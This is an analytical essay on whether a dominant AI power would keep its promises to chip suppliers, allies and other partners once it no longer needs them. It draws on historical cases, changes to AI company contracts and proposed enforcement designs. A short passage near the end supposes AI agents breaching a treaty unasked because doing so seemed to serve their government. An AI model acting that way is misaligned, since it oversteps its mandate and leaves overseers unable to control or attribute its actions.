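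The leader may eventually find ways to do without this help. Better vaccines, air filters and sensors at its own borders would make foreign samples less valuable. AI systems that can break into foreign computers might find and disable a rogue agent without permission. Nobody can say how soon such defences would be good enough. They would have to work almost every time, so a cautious leader might still want help long after it stopped needing foreign chips.

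The option of starting a rival project could give leverage to the largest number of countries. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that even if the United States and China both gave it up, they would still have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the necessary robots and AI. He expects someone to go ahead because the profits would be so large. A leader that wanted to keep the only automated economy would need every state with enough energy, materials and access to AI to hold back. Those states would include many small partners to whom it had promised a share, and each would have leverage because a single country that went ahead could spoil the arrangement.

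This leverage lasts until the leader is so far ahead that a new project no longer worries it, or until it can detect and stop one by force without help. A leader that is unsure of its position has more reason to worry. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, so a small country starting late might soon seem harmless. Threatening to start a project could also provoke the attack described earlier, so a partner would have to make the threat while the leader could still secure its restraint by giving up little.

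### Recognition and things that people make

Some things are valuable because humans provide them. Mohseni mentions the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that humans have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. Binder names babysitting and singing as jobs we may want humans to keep, and expects human services to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. A government may also want other countries to recognise it as legitimate and admire what it has done.

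The desire for foreigners' respect is the one dependency that abundance could strengthen. Suppose the leader values manufactured goods logarithmically, and values this respect at a steady 0.005 a year on the same scale. If it has 1,000 units, a payment of 6 lowers its value by about 0.006, so respect alone doesn't justify paying. If it has a million units, the same payment lowers its value by only about 0.000006, and respect is worth some 800 times that loss. But abundance has this effect only if the leader promised a fixed sum rather than a share of everything.

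Partners also don't need to organise a boycott to withhold admiration, because people who learn that the leader cheated will think less of it on their own. The leader can force a government to sign a statement of recognition, or buy its vote in the United Nations, but it can't force anyone to admire it. It can control what people hear about its conduct, though, and its own citizens may admire it enough for its purposes.

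Culture and personal services give a partner less leverage. A foreign singer who has never dealt with the leader has little reason to cancel a tour because the leader broke an agreement about chips, and the leader's country has singers too. Only people whose work is irreplaceable could withhold something the leader would miss, and they are rarely the people waiting for a share.

The table sets each candidate against the three tests.

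| What the leader needs | Can others withhold it over a breach? | How long would replacement take? | Could the leader seize it? | Who holds the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, though Taiwan would hesitate to do so against the United States | About a decade on Cotra's timing, perhaps several on Lee's | The factories, but much of the know-how is in people's heads | TSMC and Taiwan |
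| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, cheaply during a shortage | Until supply catches up, in 2028 or later | Only by taking over factories in South Korea and elsewhere | Three manufacturers |
| Refined minerals | Yes, China has done so | Several years, and stockpiles help the leader meanwhile | Hardly, from a nuclear-armed state | China |
| Power and sites abroad | Yes | Four to six years after automation takes off | Only by occupying the country | Host governments |
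| New investment | Yes | Until sales cover spending | No, though it can keep past investments | Large investors |
| Customers | Weakly, unless a few are very large | Until the leader makes what it now buys | No | Mostly scattered buyers |
| Staff, soldiers and officials | Yes, by resigning or refusing orders | Software staff soonest, physical workers and officials later | Partly, by conscription or threats | The leader's own people |
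| Help against cross-border dangers | Only help that partners wouldn't give for their own sake | Unknown, until the leader can protect itself alone | Partly, by hacking or force | Most states, including small partners |
| Sincere respect | Yes, without any organising | Machines can't supply it, but the leader's own citizens might | No | People everywhere, each a little |

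## What stronger parties did when they stopped needing a partner

No AI leader has yet stopped needing its partners, so evidence about how one might treat them has to come from stronger parties in other settings. The most useful cases are those in which a government made a promise when it needed help and had to decide whether to keep it when it needed much less.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain started the world's first research project to design an atomic bomb, and its findings helped persuade the United States to begin its own. The American project soon dwarfed the British one. In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which pooled the two countries' scientists and resources. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

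Britain's share of the later benefits was much vaguer. The president would set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war, and Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered "fair and just". A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle questions of interpretation. Scientists would exchange research freely, but the two countries would share information about building and running large plants only as far as it helped finish the bomb quickly, so Britain's access to the knowledge it would most want afterwards depended on American wartime need.

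Roosevelt made a clearer promise in September 1944 at his family home in Hyde Park. He and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* recounts what happened next. Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, wrote the memorandum for colleagues in the early 1950s.

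The United States needed Britain much less after the bombs worked in August 1945. British scientists had already contributed their ideas, and Britain couldn't take them back. That November, President Truman, Britain's new prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", but Truman and Attlee then disagreed about what it meant. Attlee wanted help with plutonium reactors and argued that Britain was entitled to it because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant more when he signed.

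American officials had other reasons to refuse. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a new agreement would have become public. The officials feared this would upset talks on international control of atomic energy, in which the United States later proposed the Baruch Plan, in June 1946. They also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The joint committee couldn't resolve the dispute and referred it back to the governments.

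In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, which cut Britain off by restricting what Americans could share with any foreign country. Roosevelt had made the wartime agreements with Britain and kept them secret, so Congress passed the Act without knowing about them. He had died in April 1945, and American officials couldn't find their copy of one of the agreements, the Hyde Park note. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement.

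The United States still needed only one thing from Britain, its share of the uranium ore. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries split all new ore equally, and Britain piled up far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they reached a new settlement, the *modus vivendi*. Arneson told his colleagues that the United States had consistently received most of the ore under it. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The settlement also replaced the Quebec Agreement. This freed Britain from the American president's control over its atomic industry but ended its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

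This fits the keeping condition fairly well. After the war, Britain got a deal in return for future shipments of ore, but nothing for its past contribution. The deal gave Britain much less than the full collaboration Roosevelt had promised. An AI partner that has handed over its know-how but still supplies one input should expect to negotiate over what it gets for that input.

The breach did the United States very little harm. American bombers moved to British bases in 1948, and Britain joined the new North Atlantic alliance in 1949. Outsiders could not react to the breach at the time, because the text of the Quebec Agreement only became public in 1954. Britain had to pay for its own bomb. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, five years after the first American one.

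By then American interests had changed again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had alarmed Americans about Soviet missiles. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. That July the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement covering nuclear materials, technology and information. About twelve years after the McMahon Act, Britain got roughly what Roosevelt had promised, but only once it had shown that it could build the weapons without American help.

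Fear of spies could also explain the American withdrawal. In early 1946 a spy scandal broke over Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb as part of the British team, confessed to doing the same. Cooperation on ore continued throughout, which looks like self-interest, but a government worried only about spies would also have continued it, because sharing ore reveals no secrets. Personal views mattered too. By Prime Minister Macmillan's account, President Eisenhower said he was ashamed of the McMahon Act, but he had been in office for more than five years before the law changed enough to restore the partnership.

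### Treaties with Native American nations

Between the Revolutionary War and about 1900, the United States signed almost 600 treaties and similar agreements with Native American nations. At first it often needed their help. In 1778 American commanders wanted to cross Delaware land to attack the British at Detroit. In return for passage and warriors, a treaty offered the Delawares the prospect of leading a Native state with its own representation in Congress. Congress had to approve the state, and it never did. In 1782 American militiamen killed nearly a hundred unarmed Christian Delawares who had taken no part in the war.

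The new country was still weak for a generation afterwards and had reason to avoid provoking its neighbours. In the 1780s the army evicted settlers from land north of the Ohio River, partly because the government feared a war, though the settlers kept coming back. Native nations were also useful friends and dangerous enemies because they could seek support from the British in Canada and the Spanish in Florida.

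The War of 1812 largely removed that option. Britain had relied on Native allies in the war, and at the 1814 peace talks its negotiators demanded a permanent Native territory between the United States and Canada. They dropped the demand when it stood in the way of peace. That same year, Cherokee and Creek warriors helped General Andrew Jackson defeat a hostile faction of Creeks. Jackson then made the Creek nation give up more than 20 million acres, including land that belonged to Creeks who had fought for him. As president in 1830, he signed the Indian Removal Act. By the end of the decade the army had also forced the Cherokees off land that earlier treaties had guaranteed them, and thousands had died.

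The consequences of breaking these promises depended on whether the other side could fight back. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal for seven years, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers. Most other Native nations in the Southeast could not inflict comparable losses, and no foreign power was willing to do so on their behalf.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, measured how the terms changed. He digitised all the treaties and used scaling, a statistical technique that places documents on a line according to how similar their text is. Scaling finds the dimension along which the documents differ most, without the researcher deciding in advance which phrases count as harsh. Spirling then used the words in the treaties to check that this dimension ran from milder terms to harsher ones.

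Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, found that treaty terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century because the United States became stronger, economically and militarily, relative to the tribes. He traces the difference in power to the 1820s, about fifty years before Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes in 1871. That change could also have led to worse terms, but Spirling found that it had little effect. He also notes that the government did not always deliver what the treaties promised.

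This result is close to what we would expect from the keeping condition, but it concerns the terms of *new* agreements, so a harsh treaty that the government kept would score worse than a generous one that it broke. The growth of American power is also hard to separate from everything else that rose steadily over the century, such as the number of settlers and their demand for land. And the reform of 1871 came so late that better procedures may have had little left to protect. The effect might have been larger if Congress had changed the procedures in 1800.

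In 1871 Congress stopped recognising tribes as independent nations but agreed to honour about 368 existing treaties, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. The government went on signing "agreements" with tribes, and the earlier treaties kept the force of law, as the survey chapter *Treaties and Treaty Making* describes. The promises were therefore still formally in force when the Supreme Court had to decide how far they bound the government.

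In an 1867 treaty with the Kiowas and Comanches, the United States promised that nobody could take any more of their shared reservation unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 government commissioners collected signatures for a sale of most of the land. Kiowa leaders said the commissioners had misled the signers and had not reached three quarters, but Congress approved the sale in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Hitchcock.

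In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf, holding that Congress had full power over the tribes' property and could override a treaty with them. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to look into the claims of fraud. Settlers had been moving onto the land since 1901. The three-quarters rule was clear and measurable, but it failed because the only body that could enforce it was part of the government that wanted to break it.

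American courts later gave some of these promises force again. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to as much as half of the harvestable fish passing their traditional fishing places. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, mostly interest, to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877 in breach of a similar three-quarters rule. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. These remedies took about a century, and by then the tribes' members were American citizens who could vote and sue, which a foreign partner of an AI leader would not be.

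### Western Europe after 1945

In 1945 the United States made close to half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have treated Western Europe much more harshly than it did. Between 1948 and 1952 it gave about $13 billion in aid through the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants, costing a little over 1 percent of its national income a year. In 1949 it promised to help defend its European allies, and it has kept troops in Europe ever since. Whether this is an example of a strong party keeping its word when it didn't need to depends on why the United States acted this way.

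The simplest explanation for American generosity after the war is that the United States still needed Europe. The Soviet Union threatened to dominate the continent, and American planners wanted its factories, bases and soldiers on their side. American treatment of Britain before and after the United States came to see the Soviet Union as an enemy supports this. In August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, Truman ended Lend-Lease, the programme that had supplied Britain since 1941. The loan that followed carried interest and required Britain to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars. When Britain tried this in 1947, its reserves drained within weeks. The McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, came in the same period. The United States became generous when relations with the Soviet Union broke down, although the American public and many of the officials were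 the same.

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offered a different explanation in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a great war knows that its advantage will shrink, so while it is still strong, it benefits from building institutions that others will want to keep. It reassures them by accepting limits on itself. On this view, the United States gave up some freedom of action in the 1940s in exchange for an order that would still serve it when it was weaker.

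Ikenberry's argument is more encouraging than the one about the Soviet threat because it gives a dominant state a reason for restraint even without an enemy. But that reason applies only if the state expects to decline. An AI leader that thinks rivals might catch up within ten or twenty years is in roughly the position the United States was in, while one that expects its lead to grow or last permanently has no such reason for restraint.

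Other accounts stress European requests or American beliefs. The historian Geir Lundestad (1986) called American influence in Western Europe an "empire by invitation", because European governments asked the United States to stay and commit itself. Many American officials blamed the collapse of trade in the 1930s for the war and wanted prosperous customers for American exports. Voters and officials also felt more sympathy for democracies that had fought alongside them. That sympathy could survive a decisive AI lead, but it's the hardest of these motives to measure, and it did little for Britain in 1946.

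Later events only partly show which explanation is right. The United States kept the alliance after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and admitted three new members in 1999, which counts against the view that only the Soviet threat mattered. But with no strong enemy, the promise to defend Europe had also become much easier to keep, and the number of American troops there fell from over 300,000 to about 100,000.

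The United States broke a promise to these same allies when it became expensive to keep. Since the 1940s it had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 those governments held far more dollars than the American gold stock could cover, and President Nixon stopped the exchange without consulting them. The system of fixed exchange rates fell apart within two years. No ally left the alliance over it, since they all still wanted American protection. A leader whose partners depend on it can lose little by breaking some of its promises to them while keeping others.

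At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin promised free elections in Poland, which his army occupied. Poland's communist government rigged the election it held in January 1947. Stalin needed nothing from Polish voters, so the promise was protected only by how Britain and the United States might react, and they didn't force him to keep it. Yet his conduct in Poland helped convince Western governments that he was a threat, and they responded with aid and an alliance that heavily burdened the Soviet Union for the next forty years. A stronger party that underestimates how onlookers will react can break its promise and suffer a heavy penalty that does nothing for the wronged partner.

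### AI companies

AI companies have also changed or withdrawn promises in the past year or so. These cases show how companies loosen their promises when bargaining power shifts. They are much weaker evidence of how a company would behave if it needed nobody, because all of these companies still need customers, investors and computing power.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to an explicit plan for outgrowing a partner. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the deal covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording over the following years. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so OpenAI would both make the announcement and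 gain from it.

In the terms of the keeping condition, Microsoft had agreed in writing to an ending risk that its partner controlled, and it still invested more than $13 billion. The known end didn't unravel the relationship, probably because Microsoft expected to earn enough before AGI arrived to make the investment worthwhile. The clause also set out openly what Microsoft would lose, so Microsoft could price in the loss, which Britain couldn't do in 1943.

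As OpenAI's systems improved, Microsoft negotiated the risk away in two steps. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the agreement of Microsoft, its largest investor, to turn its own business into a public benefit corporation. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the deal extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and required independent experts to verify any claim of AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the experts confirmed AGI.

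In April 2026 the companies removed the clause altogether. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a report that the change was prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 however far the technology advances, but it is no longer exclusive. iClarified (2026) adds that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft at the same rate until 2030, up to a cap.

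Each revision came when OpenAI wanted something that Microsoft could block, and Microsoft used that leverage to make its rights less dependent on OpenAI's judgement. A partner can do this only while it still has something to withhold. The new terms also end in 2032, after which OpenAI owes Microsoft no licence. If AI advances as quickly as some at these companies expect, most of the value could come after that.

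OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular coding tool built partly on OpenAI's models, moved much faster. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply future models. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

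OpenAI presented this as a response to other people's breaches, and it wasn't itself a breach. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI was refusing to deal with a new owner because of its record, much as the Maghribi merchants turned away known cheats.

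Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. The research firm IDC (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Outsiders couldn't tell which motive mattered more, because both led to the same decision. An AI leader that wanted to drop a partner could likewise cite a breach of the terms, and the partner might struggle to prove that this was an excuse.

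The damage was limited because Cursor had alternatives. OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of its user traffic, and developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, promised more computing power for Anthropic's models in Cursor. If OpenAI were several years ahead, there would be no close competitor to offer partners this kind of support.

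On the day of the deadline, OpenAI extended access without naming a new end date. On 2 December it reversed its decision to end access. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports a new agreement under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains its most capable one, Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

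OpenAI has not explained its change of mind either. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to sign it up as a data-centre customer. If so, mutual need ended the boycott in a little over three months. Such a quick end would help a partner that a leader has dropped unfairly, but hurt one hoping that onlookers will boycott a leader that cheated it.

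In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised the public that it would pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Here the promise weakened because the company's lead was too *small*. A pause does the company more harm when a rival can use the time to overtake it, which raises *c* in the keeping condition. With the base numbers, a promise is worth keeping at *c* = 6 but not at *c* = 10. The people the pledge protected also supplied nothing they could withhold as a group. A much larger lead would lower *c* for a pause, so it could make promises of restraint easier to keep while removing the reasons to keep promises to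 pay.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, before the old wording had required any pause, and a company may sincerely conclude that pausing would achieve little if other developers carried on. But the change shows partners who rely on a voluntary policy that the leader alone can decide to rewrite it when circumstances change.

### How the choice of cases affects the evidence

People remember broken promises better than kept ones. A treaty that a strong state honoured for fifty years leaves no lawsuit or angry telegrams, so anyone looking for examples will find too many betrayals. The earlier counts of foreign investments help correct this bias because they include the investments that host governments never seized, which were most of them. A fair test would list every case in which a strong party stopped needing a partner before looking at what that party did. Nobody seems to have made such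 a list.

Most of the historical cases above also come from the United States, which has an unusually strong legislature and courts. Both the McMahon Act and *Lone Wolf* depended on those institutions. A leading country with a different constitution might break its promises in different ways, or find it easier to keep them when the public opposes them.

In each case, some other cause also pushed towards the outcome that need would predict.

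| Promise | What the stronger side still needed | Other causes of the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic information for Britain | Uranium ore | Spy scandals, a change of president, a secret promise that Congress knew nothing about |
| Land and self-government for Native nations | Little after the 1820s | Racism, pressure from settlers |
| Protection for Western Europe | Allies against the Soviet Union | Sympathy for fellow democracies, memories of the 1930s |
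| Free elections in Poland | Nothing from Polish voters | Communist ideology, fear of another invasion through Poland |

Racism is the most serious problem with the Native American case, which comes closest to a stronger party that needed nothing from its partners. Many Americans thought promises to Native people counted for less than promises to Europeans, so need might have mattered less than the table suggests. But the government had been more careful with its promises in the 1780s, when prejudice was hardly weaker. An AI leader might respect its partners more than Jackson respected Native nations, though people in charge of a far stronger economy could also come to look down on those outside it.

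Studies of military alliances avoid some of these problems because they count every case in a period. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) found that when war triggered the obligations of alliances from 1816 to 1944, states did what they had promised about three times in four. That figure probably understates how reliable alliances are, because attackers prefer victims whose allies they expect to stay away.

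In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break their word if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Major powers broke their promises more often than minor ones, and democracies did so less often than other states. The pattern for power matches the cases here, but Leeds counted losses of power as well as gains, and a state too weak to help its ally is in a very different position from one that no longer needs it.

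## Arrangements that keep the leader answerable

While the leader still wants a partner's help, the partner can try to create a lasting dependency, or a penalty that works even if the leader no longer depends on the partner. Most proposals of this kind, including those by Forethought and by Patell and Guest, concern very large bargains between major powers. A supplier waiting for a share of profits can use only some of their ideas.

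### Growing in step

The most direct way to stop one side outgrowing the other is for both to grow at the same pace. In Forethought's version, two major powers agree to roughly maintain their starting balance of power. If one grows too fast or takes more than its share, the other retaliates on a similar scale, so neither becomes strong enough to ignore the other. This keeps the ending risk *h* near zero, which in the base case is enough for the promise to hold.

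Forethought lists three requirements:

- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
- Growth is balanced, so that no single breach can be decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to prefer future cooperation to what one breach would bring.

In the earlier example based on Powell's model, bargaining broke down when one side's chance of winning a war jumped by about 14 percentage points in a year. An agreement to grow in step therefore needs a way to detect any hidden change of that size before it takes effect.

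The precedents come from nuclear arms control. The SALT and START agreements limited American and Soviet weapons, and the two sides used satellites and, under START, inspectors on the ground to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had little to gain by striking first. Forethought suggests that AI powers might likewise keep the ability to disable each other's systems.

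The later history is less encouraging, because a proportionate response only works if the stronger side minds it. In 2002, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was much weaker, the United States left the 1972 treaty after giving the required six months' notice. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never come into force, and the United States did not return to the 1972 treaty.

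A leader could also escape oversight by growing in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well inspectors could enforce limits on AI hardware. They expect inspectors to be able to control known chips, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and new chips, because few companies make them. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

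That is about 5 percent of the total, so hidden hardware alone probably wouldn't overturn the balance between two near-equals. A better algorithm might, because it would let the same chips do more, and satellites couldn't detect it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China stop instead of growing together. They would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence and be the first members of its governing council, and each would do its own checking. A halt also keeps *h* low, but it postpones the benefits that partners were promised.

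None of this lets a chip manufacturer retaliate, since it can't grow into a rival. It could still benefit indirectly, because while two AI powers are evenly matched, neither can risk losing a supplier to the other.

### Deals that come up for renewal

The parties could also promise less at a time. Forethought suggests an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. This keeps the leader's unmet obligations from growing as large. The leader will meet a small obligation even when the risk of the relationship ending is high enough to make it abandon a large one, so the promise can survive much more risk if the parties settle what they owe at the end of each short stage.

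The weakness of this arrangement is that it expires. A leader that has grown stronger will demand better terms at renewal, so both sides have a reason to race for a good bargaining position before then. A known last year also brings back backward unravelling. In that year the leader gives up 6 to protect a new agreement that is worth 9.5 to it if renewal is certain. It will therefore do so only if renewal is at least 63 percent likely, and the leader is the party most likely to refuse to renew. A partner that expects a refusal has reason to stop cooperating years earlier.

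The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no expiry date, but it allowed certain members to call a conference to review it once it had been in force for thirty years. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. In 1991, when the thirty years were up, members signed a ban on mining. However, they were giving up minerals that nobody could yet extract at a profit, whereas an AI leader would be giving up something it could use at once.

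Partners could also renew early. If the parties to a 20-year agreement had to settle the following decade by year 10, they would always have at least ten years of cooperation to lose. A leader that refused in year 10 would reveal its plans ten years before the agreement ended. But the agreement might then collapse immediately, since both sides would know which year was the last.

### Merged functions and a joint enforcer

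Two powers that each run the same function could hand it to one shared body, and so come to rely on each other. This raises *v*, because the leader would have to rebuild the function if it broke away. The early members of what became the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, and many later adopted a shared currency. One explicit aim was to make conflict between them less thinkable.

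A leader that has merged its institutions with its partners' can still leave if it pays to rebuild its own. Britain left the European Union in 2020, after 47 years, although leaving disrupted its trade. Rebuilding could cost an AI leader much less, because regulating markets and running customs are mostly office work, which advanced AI might take over early. Merging physical production, such as chip factories that need machines in both countries, would bind the leader for longer. But the leader would have good reasons to want a backup plant, since wars and earthquakes also interrupt supplies, and a partner would struggle to tell a precaution from a plan to leave.

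Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) that rival powers develop frontier AI together, so that neither becomes the sole leader. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb suggests that joint development is not enough if all the plants are in one country. AI differs in a way that helps the weaker side, because a trained model is a file. A partner with a complete copy can keep using it after a breach if it has the chips, though it would still have no right to the next model.

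A bolder idea is for the two sides to jointly build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. The penalty would not depend on the leader needing its partner, so the leader would give up 6 to keep its promise if it expected the force to make it lose at least 6.3 a year later for breaking it.

States have never built an enforcer stronger than any of them, because capturing it would have become the most valuable prize in politics. Forethought argues that AI could change that, since both sides could design the controlling systems together, make them tamper-proof and check their motives. But Patell and Guest describe even getting AI to refuse certain requests reliably as an unsolved technical problem, and an undetected flaw in such a powerful force could be disastrous. The enforcer must also keep up with the leader. If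 the leader's strength doubled every year and the enforcer's stayed the same, after three years the enforcer would have an eighth of its original strength relative to the leader.

### Assets the leader would forfeit

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about *reducible costs*, which a party pays in advance and recovers later if it behaves as promised. Their main example is escrow, in which the leader hands money, chips or other assets to a third party that returns them only if the leader keeps its promise.

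We can calculate the required deposit, *E*, from the base numbers. We assume that the third party always notices a breach, that the leader cannot take the deposit back by force, and that the deposit earns no interest. We also set *h* at 0.4, slightly above the level at which the leader stops paying.

1. Without a deposit, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.95 × 0.6 × 10, or 5.7. Paying costs 6, so the leader breaks its promise.
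2. Suppose the leader gets the deposit back when it stops needing the partner, provided it has paid every instalment due by then. *E* then has the same role as *D* in the earlier condition, the amount by which a leader that kept its word is better off afterwards.
3. The condition becomes 6 ≤ 0.95 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4*E*).
4. It holds if *E* is at least about 0.8.

A small deposit is enough because the leader still needs the partner's next delivery, and that need gives it nearly all of its incentive to keep its promise. But the leader gets the deposit back just as it stops needing the partner, so nothing protects the instalments due after that.

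Now suppose *v* is zero and instalments are still due. The leader will pay an instalment of 6 today to recover a deposit of *E* next year only if 0.95*E* is at least 6, so *E* must be at least 6.3. Ten yearly instalments need ten such deposits, or 63 in all, each returned a year after the leader pays the instalment it covers.

The leader would lock up 63 to guarantee payments of 60. If it had that much to spare, the partner would do better to ask for the money. Escrow makes more sense when the leader can't deliver yet, or can go on using what it has deposited. Patell and Guest suggest computing power as the deposit for this reason. The leader could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

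The chips would give the partner a new *v*, and they could support a promise with no end date if losing them would leave the leader worse off by at least 6.3 a year. That loss shrinks as the chips age or as the leader installs better ones at home, so the leader would have to keep adding to the deposit.

A deposit can also become too small as the promise grows. Suppose the leader promised a share of its output that is worth 6 today, and its output doubles every year. After five years the instalment is 192, and a deposit of 6.3 covers about 3 percent of it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. For a promise to give up world dominance, the deposit would have to match the whole gain from dominating, which no government is likely to accept.

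The leader might also take the deposit back. If it had an even chance of doing so after a breach, the deposit would have to double from 6.3 to 12.6. The custodian could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time to keep them. A missed payment is harder to judge than an attack. If forfeited assets go to the partner, it has a motive to allege breaches that never happened, but if the custodian destroys them, the partner gets no compensation.

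Some penalties could be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report serious non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so no other country could block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese objections.

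Sanctions work only on a country that still needs to trade. Patell and Guest therefore imagine a physical penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to the leader's military data centres when it detects a first strike. A rival might forge the evidence that triggers the switch, so the leader would want a high standard of proof, while the rival would want one the leader could not evade.

### AI systems that refuse to break the promise

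The leader's own AI systems might help hold it to its promises. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. The proposal is partly meant to secure promises to share AI's benefits.

This arrangement makes the promise harder to break. If getting around the refusal lowers the leader's payoff by *r*, breaking the promise saves it only c − r, and the leader gains by keeping its word when c − r ≤ δ(1 − h)v. Once the partner has nothing to offer, an *r* of 6 is enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

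Without such a constraint, AI agents could make governments less reliable than they are now. Today a government's staff may refuse to carry out a breach, or leak it. Agents loyal to the government but indifferent to the law would do neither. They might also breach a treaty unasked because doing so seemed to serve the government, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it. Even an honest government would then find it hard to prove its good faith.

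An AI agent that refuses forbidden orders is better at enforcing a promise of restraint than a promise to provide money or access. If the agent refuses to attack a partner's computers, it prevents that attack unless somebody else carries it out. But a leader can default on a payment by doing nothing, which leaves the agent no order to refuse. To enforce that promise, the agent would need authority to send the money or grant the access itself, and the leader would have to give up control of both.

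Automation could strengthen the constraint over time, because as the leader employs fewer people who could do the work themselves, it has to rely more on the systems that the treaty binds.

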